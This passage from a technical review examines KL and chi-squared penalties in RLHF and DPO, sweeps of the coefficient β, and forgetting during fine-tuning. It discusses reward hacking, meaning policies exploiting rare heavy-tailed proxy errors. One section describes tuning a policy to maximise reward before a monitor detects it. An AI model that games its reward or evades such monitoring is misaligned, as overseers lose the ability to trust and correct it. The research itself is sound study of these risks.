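Their construction takes a few responses with enormous errors and makes them slightly more common. Suppose the proxy score of a reference model's response exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for any *t* above 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses, and their average is 15,000. If a policy produces such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average proxy reward rises by 15 and its KL is

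$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a KL of 0.02 nats could raise their average by at most 0.17. Targeting scores above a million gives the same gain of 15 at 0.0003 nats. In general, the policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes, so even a large β cannot rule such policies out.

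If the true reward has no heavy tail, the gain in true reward must approach zero as the KL does. In the example, at least 99.9% of the responses are like the reference model's, so people comparing the two models would hardly ever see a difference. The human win rate would be close to 50%, which would reveal the problem despite the large increase in average proxy reward.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. Under these conditions, whatever the current β, some smaller β, and hence a larger KL, would give a higher true reward.

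They tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but Llama's texts are a more realistic test because the KL penalty keeps a policy close to a language model.

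Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about *e*⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models' scores are consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are also light-tailed.

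Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses within 1 point of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but nearly all the highest proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find such errors in the open models.

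Even with heavy-tailed errors, training would not necessarily find these harmful policies, because many other policies also have high proxy reward and the training process determines which one a run reaches. Developers can also prevent the problem by limiting the range of the reward. This has a drawback when true rewards take extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

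### A chi-squared penalty instead of KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. For whole responses, this is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared averages the probability ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared is much larger than KL when a policy makes a few very rare responses more common, as the heavy-tail example shows.

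| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary behaviour goes from 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Scores above 10,000 go from one in a trillion to 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Scores above a million go from one in 10¹⁸ to 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

A KL penalty is the same for the changes in the first two rows and very small for the third. A chi-squared penalty would allow the first change and block the other two.

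Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, when this makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. This is a stricter test than over-optimisation. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, over-optimisation begins at the KL where the gold reward peaks, but reward hacking begins only at four times that KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

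They prove that the gain in proxy reward, minus a penalty based on chi-squared, gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let *c* be their correlation. The proxy equals *c* times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − *c*²). Tuning can raise the average of this remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so

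$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \frac{\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}}{c}$$

This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. A higher correlation makes the penalty smaller.

The guarantee is useful only when the policy stays close to the reference model. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8, and the policy is ideal for the KL penalty. At a KL of 0.1 nats, the proxy then gains 0.45 standard deviations and the true reward is guaranteed to gain at least 0.21. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at about 0.9 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller policy had a KL of 18 nats, where chi-squared for whole responses is at least *e*¹⁸ − 1, or about 66 million, so the formula guarantees no gain. That policy still won most of its comparisons with human-written summaries, so the lack of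 a guarantee does not mean that tuning has failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares, from the probabilities each policy gives to its next actions to how often it reaches each combination of situation and action. They estimate the difference with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They tested the method on RLHF and on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and report higher true reward than with the usual type of penalty in all four. Chi-squared was often better than KL and tended to be less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Only one of the settings involved a language model, so the evidence for changing the penalty in preference tuning is still limited.

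## Experiments that vary the strength of the KL penalty

A large KL penalty coefficient, β, can keep a policy so close to its reference model that the policy fails to learn much of what people prefer. Training the same model at several values of β shows at which values this happens, but the best value depends on the setup, and β alone does not determine how far a policy moves from the reference model.

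### What β controls in RLHF

In the ideal RLHF solution, a reward gap between two responses multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β). For a gap of 1, this factor is *e* when β is 1, *e*¹⁰ when β is 0.1 and *e*²⁰ when β is 0.05. How much this changes the policy depends on how often the reference model already gives the better response.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Better response, starting at 50% | KL (nats) | Better response, starting at one in a million | KL (nats) |
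|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 | 2.7 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.69 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.999% | 0.69 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes almost nothing when the base model already gives the better response 50% of the time. If the base model gives it one time in a million, the same change turns it from a rare response into the usual one and raises the KL divergence from 0.19 to 13.8 nats.

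The scale of the rewards matters as much as β because the optimal policy depends only on their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model so that its scores for the reference model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's KL is σ²/(2β²). At β = 0.1, that is 50 nats when σ is 1 and 200 nats when σ is 2, so a β copied from another project may give a very different policy.

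Those are the KLs of ideal policies. A real run usually starts at a KL of zero, and its final KL also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a reward they could compute exactly, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL by reweighting a large sample of the reference model's responses. After 2 million training samples, their policies' rewards were still well below this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs.

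### What β controls in DPO

In DPO, β is part of the loss, which for one pair is −log σ(β*m*), where the margin *m* is how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. σ(β*m*) is the model's implied probability that people choose the preferred response. For that probability to reach 90%, the margin must be 4.4 nats at β = 0.5, 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

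Differentiating the loss gives each pair a weight of β σ(−β*m*), which has dropped to a fifth of its starting value when the implied probability reaches 90%. With a small β, pairs keep pushing the policy away from the reference model for longer. But the weight never reaches zero, so if nothing else in the data contradicts a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. The final KL therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

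### A sweep with a best value in the middle

Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, tested five values of β with Selective-DPO, a variant of DPO that applies the loss to only 40% of the tokens. It favours tokens to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does in preferred responses, and a lower probability in rejected ones. Dong trained the policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT, for two passes over 80,000 preference pairs.

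GPT-4-Turbo judged the policy's responses to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, against those of an older model. The second benchmark, MT-Bench, scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| β | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.15 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.34 | 22.5% |
| 0.02 | 7.28 | 21.8% |
| 0.05 | 7.19 | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.06 | 17.9% |

Both measures peak at 0.01. Dong's explanation is that smaller values let the policy stray too far, while larger ones stop it from learning the preferences. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the KL divergence of any run. With 500 queries, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the win rates at 0.01 and 0.02 are too close to tell apart. The lower scores at both ends of the range are more convincing because they appear on both benchmarks.

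The reference model in this sweep was a separate, instruction-tuned model with 10 billion parameters, so the policy began training some distance away from it. A large β here does not hold the policy near its own starting point, and moving closer to the reference would probably have improved the policy. Even at β = 0.1, the policy won more comparisons than the SFT model (12.1%) and ordinary DPO with the SFT model as reference (13.4%). Replacing the 10-billion-parameter reference with a 0.5-billion-parameter one lowered the win rate at the best β by 8 points, more than the whole range across the sweep. The results support choosing an intermediate β, but they provide little evidence about whether a small KL from the policy's starting model means that the policy failed to learn.

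### The same β with different data

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 while using DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their alignment score is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Their general ability score averages five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

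A smaller β generally raised the alignment score, and a larger one preserved more general ability. Kim and colleagues plot the scores at each β without listing them, and consider 0.1 a good balance. The figures they list for β = 0.1 show how much the outcome depends on the data. These are the results for Llama on the helpfulness comparisons:

| Training data, all at β = 0.1 | Alignment score | General score |
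|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 61.6 | 76.9 |
| All 43,835 pairs | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| A random 5% | 64.8 | 74.8 |
| The 5% that BALIGN selects | 66.3 | 76.0 |

BALIGN, the team's selection method, selects pairs whose responses have similar lengths and are about equally likely per token under the reference model, and whose wording differs from that of general-ability datasets. Three passes over the full set take about 1,000 updates, while three passes over a 5% subset take about 50. The run on the full set lost more than 5 points of general ability and still had a lower alignment score than the BALIGN run. The two 5% runs had the same number of updates, so the difference between them comes from which pairs they used.

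Length matters because the margin in DPO adds up over tokens. Suppose tuning makes every token of both responses 0.01 nats likelier, and the preferred response is 300 tokens longer. The margin is then 3 nats, although the model has not learned to tell a good response from a bad one. Pairs also cause trouble when the reference model already finds one response much likelier than the other. The team divided the data into fifths by the size of this imbalance and trained on each. Training on the most balanced fifth lowered general ability by 0.08 points and raised alignment by 3.3, while training on the least balanced fifth lowered general ability by 3.5 points and raised alignment by only 1.8.

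The alignment score is a weak measure of preference fit because it compares the probabilities of two fixed texts that the policy may never produce. No person or model judges what the policy writes. If the rejected text is 5% more likely than the preferred one under the reference model, a shift of 0.05 nats is enough to reverse their order, so the score can rise while the policy's responses hardly change. Kim and colleagues also don't report KL divergences, so their sweep shows the effect of β on forgetting more clearly than the effect of distance from the reference model.

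### Variation between runs

For ideal policies, a smaller β gives a larger KL and a higher reward, unless the policy has nothing left to gain. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, did not find this in practice. They compared PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, at a range of penalty coefficients. KLQ trains the model to predict the reward still to come after each possible next token, minus future penalties. It writes that prediction as

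$$Q = \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})} + V(\text{text so far})$$

where *V* is an estimate of how well the response is going. Because the policy is part of the formula, training the prediction also trains the policy.

The team trained versions of Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues, starting from SFT models. With both algorithms, the final reward did not rise steadily with the KL divergence. The team attributes this to noise in training. Over-optimisation doesn't explain it, because they plotted the score that training optimises, not true preference. They lacked the computing power for many repeated runs, and with only one run at each β, researchers can mistake a lucky run for a good β. The same risk applies to Dong's results.

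Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the two algorithms' responses to 32 prompts for each task. It preferred KLQ's responses at every β, although the algorithms had reached similar rewards at similar KLs. With so few prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 9 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that policies with the same KL and reward can differ in quality. The judge never compared the policies with their reference models, so the result does not show which β worked best.

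None of these three sweeps used human judges. Stiennon and colleagues did ask people to judge policies trained at different values of β, but with models from 2020. Gao and colleagues used a simulated judge and found that a larger penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early.

### Choosing the KL and adjusting β to reach it

Because the same β led to different KLs, Ziegler and colleagues fixed a target KL in some experiments and adjusted β during training. Their controller first measures the relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and then changes β by a tenth of the result:

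$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\left(1 + \frac{e}{10}\right), \qquad e = \max\left(-0.2,\; \min\left(0.2,\; \frac{K}{K_0} - 1\right)\right)$$

Here *K* is the measured KL and *K*₀ is the target. Suppose the target is 6 nats. If the KL is 9 nats, the relative error is 50%, which the controller caps at 20%, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is 5.7 nats, β falls by 0.5%. Since no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

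"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set a KL target of 10 nats for continuing a text cheerfully and 6 nats for continuing it with vivid description. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so these targets are about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. People preferred the tuned model's continuation to the reference model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A KL of 6 nats was therefore enough for a large gain. The paper reports human judgements at only one target for each style, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller KL would have done as well.

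When a controller adjusts β to reach a target KL, the final KL mostly reflects the target, so β is more informative. A high final β means the reward was still pushing the policy away from the base model. If β falls towards zero and the KL stays below the target, something other than the penalty is keeping the policy close to the base model.

### A separate β for each preference pair

A single β may be too strict for some preference pairs and too loose for others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair. At each training step, it checks whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses better. Training a new model for every β would be far too slow, so the method estimates this from the two models already used in training.

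The estimate follows from the ideal solution. The log-ratio between the ideal policy and the reference model is the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Dividing β by λ therefore multiplies the log-ratio by λ, apart from the constant:

$$\log \pi_{\beta/\lambda} = \lambda \log \pi_\beta + (1 - \lambda)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \text{constant}$$

This is exact for whole responses when the policy is ideal. Lee and colleagues apply it token by token, which is an approximation. For each pair, they compute the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one at β/(1+ε), β and β/(1−ε), where ε is a small constant. If the log odds rise steadily as β falls, they use the smallest value for that pair. If the log odds rise steadily as β rises, they use the largest, and otherwise they keep β the same. They average the chosen values over the batch to get the starting β for the next step.

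Pairs that get a larger β tend to have small margins, meaning the model still separates the two responses poorly. The larger β strengthens the training signal from these difficult pairs because β multiplies each pair's weight in the DPO loss, even though a larger β normally keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The team first trained Llama-3-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on responses that GPT-4 had rated. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an automatic judge and corrects for length, the model trained with ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons, compared with 40.3% for the one trained with ordinary DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 36.7%, 32.6% and 22.3%.

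In a second experiment, they trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and used PairRM, a model that ranks responses, as the judge. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy. They also tested TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy or blends the two. TR-DPO moved further from the original reference model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. Updating the reference also makes KL figures harder to interpret, because a policy can stay close to its latest reference while moving far from the first one.

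### A game-theoretic choice of β

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) derives the KL penalty coefficient β from a game between a developer and a monitor. The developer deploys a tuned policy. The monitor reads its responses one by one and stops the deployment when it is confident they don't come from the reference model. If the monitor accepts a false-alarm probability of α, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/KL responses. At α = 0.05, that is about 30 responses for a KL of 0.1 nats and 3 for a KL of 1 nat.

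To get the most total reward before detection, the developer looks for the policy with the highest ratio of average reward to KL. Harris and colleagues prove that this is the ideal RLHF policy for one particular β, which equals that highest ratio. At that β, the reward minus the penalty is exactly zero, so the developer can find it by training a policy at a trial β, raising β if the reward exceeds the penalty, lowering it if the penalty is larger, and halving the remaining range each time.

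The method works only if the reference model's average reward is negative. Otherwise, the developer could keep the reference model and never face detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's average reward and a further margin ρ, which one can think of as the smallest improvement that makes training worthwhile. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen policy has

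$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\rho}, \qquad \text{gain in reward} = 2\rho, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{2\rho^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The KL is 0.02 nats when ρ is a tenth of a standard deviation and 2 nats when ρ is a full standard deviation. Developers using this method therefore still decide how far the policy moves, although they may find it easier to choose a minimum worthwhile gain than a penalty coefficient.

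The team rewarded Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for writing longer continuations of "Once upon a time", and GPT-5-mini rated how coherent the stories were. The experiments did not involve human preferences. The team's search found policies near the bend of the curve relating length to coherence, where making stories longer began to reduce coherence sharply. A conventional sweep with the same number of runs produced Qwen policies nearer the two extremes. The chosen Qwen policy was still far from its reference model. A test with access to the tuned policy detected it after one story on average, and detection required a log-ratio above 3 nats.

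### Training without a penalty

The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes, which have no KL penalty, are for reasoning models and tool-using agents, whose results a program can often check. Some methods that train directly on preference pairs also do without the penalty. Lee and colleagues list four that need no reference model, namely SLiC-HF, CPO, ORPO and SimPO. SimPO, for example, compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses under the policy alone. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from SimPO's developers, who trained two models with each method:

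| Method | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 22.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 26.2% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| CPO | 28.9% | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 25.8% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

All four methods improved on the starting model, so preference training can work without a KL penalty. But only SimPO beat DPO in every column, which suggests that the rest of the loss matters more than whether it includes a reference model.

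### Signs that β was too high

The most direct sign that the KL penalty kept fine-tuning from capturing more of people's preferences is that they prefer the policy from an otherwise identical run with a smaller β. A model can replace the human judges if it did not supply the training data. Because results vary between runs, the comparison needs several random seeds at each value of β. A higher training reward is not enough evidence, because it may only reflect over-optimisation.

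Developers can try a rough version of this test without retraining. They double the policy's log-probabilities for the next token, subtract the reference model's, and renormalize. The result approximates a policy trained with half the β, according to the formula that Lee and colleagues use. If a judge prefers the responses sampled this way, a new run with a smaller β is probably worthwhile. The approximation becomes less reliable as it extrapolates further from the trained policy.

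Training measurements can also show whether the penalty is keeping the KL small. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the log-ratio between policy and reference rises by 1/β for each extra point of reward among responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.1, that is 10 nats per point. If the measured slope is close to 10 and the KL has levelled off, the penalty is limiting the policy. If the slope is only 2, or the KL is still rising, the run probably needs more steps, a higher learning rate or a better optimiser.

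In DPO, the margins on the training pairs give similar information. If β is 0.5 and most margins are around 5 nats, the implied probabilities are above 90%, so the loss can't fall much further, and a smaller β would make the policy move further. If the margins are close to zero, the policy has not learned the pairs, possibly because of too little training or contradictory data.

Even when a model trained with a smaller β wins more comparisons, it may lose some of its other abilities, as generally happened in the BALIGN sweep. Whether the original β was too high then depends on how much of that loss the developers will accept.

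## Experiments on forgetting

Models that learn a new task while staying close to their starting model usually keep more of their other abilities, but KL divergence isn't a reliable measure of how much they have lost. In most of these experiments, a program could check the answers to the new task, so the results apply to human preferences only by analogy.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

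In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, with a separate set of models for each task. They trained some models by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They trained the others on the same prompts by SFT, to imitate correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

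To measure forgetting, the team tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (coding). How much a model learns and forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs.

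Models trained with reinforcement learning became more accurate on the new task while their scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed. SFT also improved accuracy on the new task, but it weakened the models' other abilities. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of other abilities. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

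On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning also reached the same accuracy as SFT at a much smaller KL from the starting model, so a small KL was compatible with learning the task well.

Benchmark scores can fall just because a model starts formatting its answers differently, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. They used a similarity measure on which identical models score 1. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and those trained by SFT scored 0.56.

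### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Training language models by reinforcement learning is too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so the team built a small task that behaves similarly. A simple network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0 and 8 are both correct answers to a picture of a 4. The network has also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on that task. They collected about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

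When they plotted forgetting against the KL on the digit task, the results of all the methods fell on a single curve. The table lists several measures of how far a network has moved and gives the R² for each, which is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL in the reverse direction, from the starting network's answers | 0.96 |
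| KL in the usual direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Some networks did not forget even though their weights changed a lot, and others forgot after small changes. For the language models, R² for the reverse direction was lower, at 0.71. The team attributes the extra scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

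They then checked whether the KL itself mattered or only the choice of training method. The digit task has many perfect policies, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the starting network, when shown a 4, gives each even digit 18% of the time and each odd digit 2%. The nearest perfect policy removes the odd digits and rescales the even ones to 20% each, at a KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. A policy that always answers 0 when shown a 4 is just as accurate, but its KL is −ln 0.18, or 1.71 nats. One of the team's ordinary SFT datasets had labels like this, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

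When the team used SFT to train a network on the nearest perfect policy instead, it forgot less than with any other method, including reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. In this task, therefore, the training method affected forgetting only through the answers the network learned to give. The team tested the nearest perfect policy as a training target only on digits.

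### Why reinforcement learning stays close

In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model learns from its own responses and also learns to avoid wrong ones. Either difference might explain the smaller KL. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One used only the model's own correct responses, and its results were similar to GRPO's. The other, SimPO, used fixed sets of correct and incorrect responses written by other models, and its results were similar to SFT's. The smaller KL therefore came from the model learning from its own responses.

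The reason is that each update starts from responses the model already gives. Removing the wrong ones gives the nearest policy that is always correct, and the update moves the model towards it. The team proves that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and certain simple families of policies, repeating this leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL from the starting model. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of the proof, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of a particular run. If the starting model is rarely correct, even the smallest KL is large.

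The argument also depends on the reward being 0 or 1. Once every response is correct, moving further from the base model cannot increase the reward. A reward model can score one acceptable response higher than another, so without a penalty the policy can keep gaining reward by moving away, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The tendency to stay close to the base model may therefore be weaker in preference tuning.

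### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL was a poorer predictor of the amount. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They measured the average loss of accuracy on tasks the models had not been trained on, which included further mathematics problems and two safety tests.

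They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. In ordinary SFT, the model imitated correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In what they call Self-SFT, it imitated its own correct responses, written before training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 60 points on the arithmetic puzzle with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere. With ordinary SFT, it gained 26 points on the puzzle and lost 36 elsewhere.

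For the two smallest models, the KL was also measured in the reverse direction. Each table cell gives the KL, followed by the percentage points lost on other tasks.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
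| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit has an R² of 0.27. A quadratic fit like the one in *RL's Razor* would have a somewhat higher R².

Much of the gap probably comes from combining tasks whose KLs differ so much. On the arithmetic puzzle, GRPO moved Llama further than either kind of SFT did on the other two tasks, yet Llama lost nothing. Calculated for each task separately, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. With only six runs per task, these figures are rough.

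Other differences in design could also matter. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and other settings, so their curves include many runs that learned and forgot only a little. Chen and colleagues have one run for each combination of model, method and task, and estimated each KL from 100 examples. Their measure of forgetting also includes safety behaviour, which fine-tuning often erodes. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* don't test safety behaviour.

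GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss for each model and task, but KL didn't reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

Self-SFT also counts against the idea that the target determines forgetting. It trains on samples from the starting model with the wrong answers removed, so its target is the nearest perfect policy. This target led to the least forgetting in the digit task, but here Llama lost almost 35 points after learning general knowledge. A likely reason is that the model trained twice on at most five responses per prompt, so it may have learned those particular responses and moved well beyond the target. The KLs of 800 to 900 on the arithmetic puzzle fit this explanation. But Qwen lost 14 points after learning general knowledge at a KL of only 3.0, so serious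 forgetting can still occur at a KL that is small compared with other runs.

Training on responses the model has recently written seems to reduce forgetting. When the team had the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached accuracy at least similar to that of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason that GRPO caused less forgetting.

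One of the tests, the automatically judged AlpacaEval, comes closer to measuring human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training. After learning the arithmetic puzzle, it won 42.0% with GRPO and none with SFT. Forgetting can therefore include the loss of preferences that earlier tuning had captured.

### A larger penalty or a mixture of old data

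In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF with a reward model trained on human judgements lowered their InstructGPT models' scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They tried two remedies, raising β and mixing training on GPT-3's pretraining data into RLHF. With a suitable amount of pretraining data, the declines on SQuAD and DROP disappeared and the reward hardly fell. Raising β lowered the reward substantially, and the scores on the two tests never fully recovered. Measuring the KL from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results.

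This may be because the penalty applies only to the prompts used in RLHF, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. A model can stay close to its reference on customers' requests and still change on reading-comprehension questions.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made a similar comparison with SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or replying with empathy, with 1,000 examples of each. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so they mixed in text from an open web collection. They measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor* and learning by how closely the model's responses matched model answers in meaning. These are the average changes in points:

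| β | Forgetting, no web text | Gain on new task, no web text | Forgetting, with web text | Gain on new task, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Some runs in the table added one web text for each training example. This removed about two-thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. Unlike in InstructGPT, a large enough penalty prevented forgetting completely, but at β = 0.1 the models also learned less than a third as much. The best compromises combined a small penalty with web text.

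The models forgot this much even though the team trained only added parameters, which amounted to less than 0.5% of each model's size, so training few parameters does not keep a model close to its starting point. Without a penalty or web text, the 14-billion-parameter model ended with a lower average on the six benchmarks than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before training.

A penalty preserves a model's faults as well as its abilities, as Elcock, Shen and colleagues show in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026). They trained four models on mathematics and programming and looked for side effects on 15 traits, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and the tendency to agree with users' opinions. SFT shifted scores on these traits by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and it improved them about as often as it worsened them.

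The team then added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. The average shift fell from 4.7 points without a penalty to 4.3 at β = 0.05, 3.8 at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 0.5. The penalty reduced beneficial changes along with harmful ones, so in preference tuning it could also preserve behavior that people dislike. The paper doesn't report the KLs or how well the models learned their new tasks at each β, so we don't know whether the penalty hindered learning.

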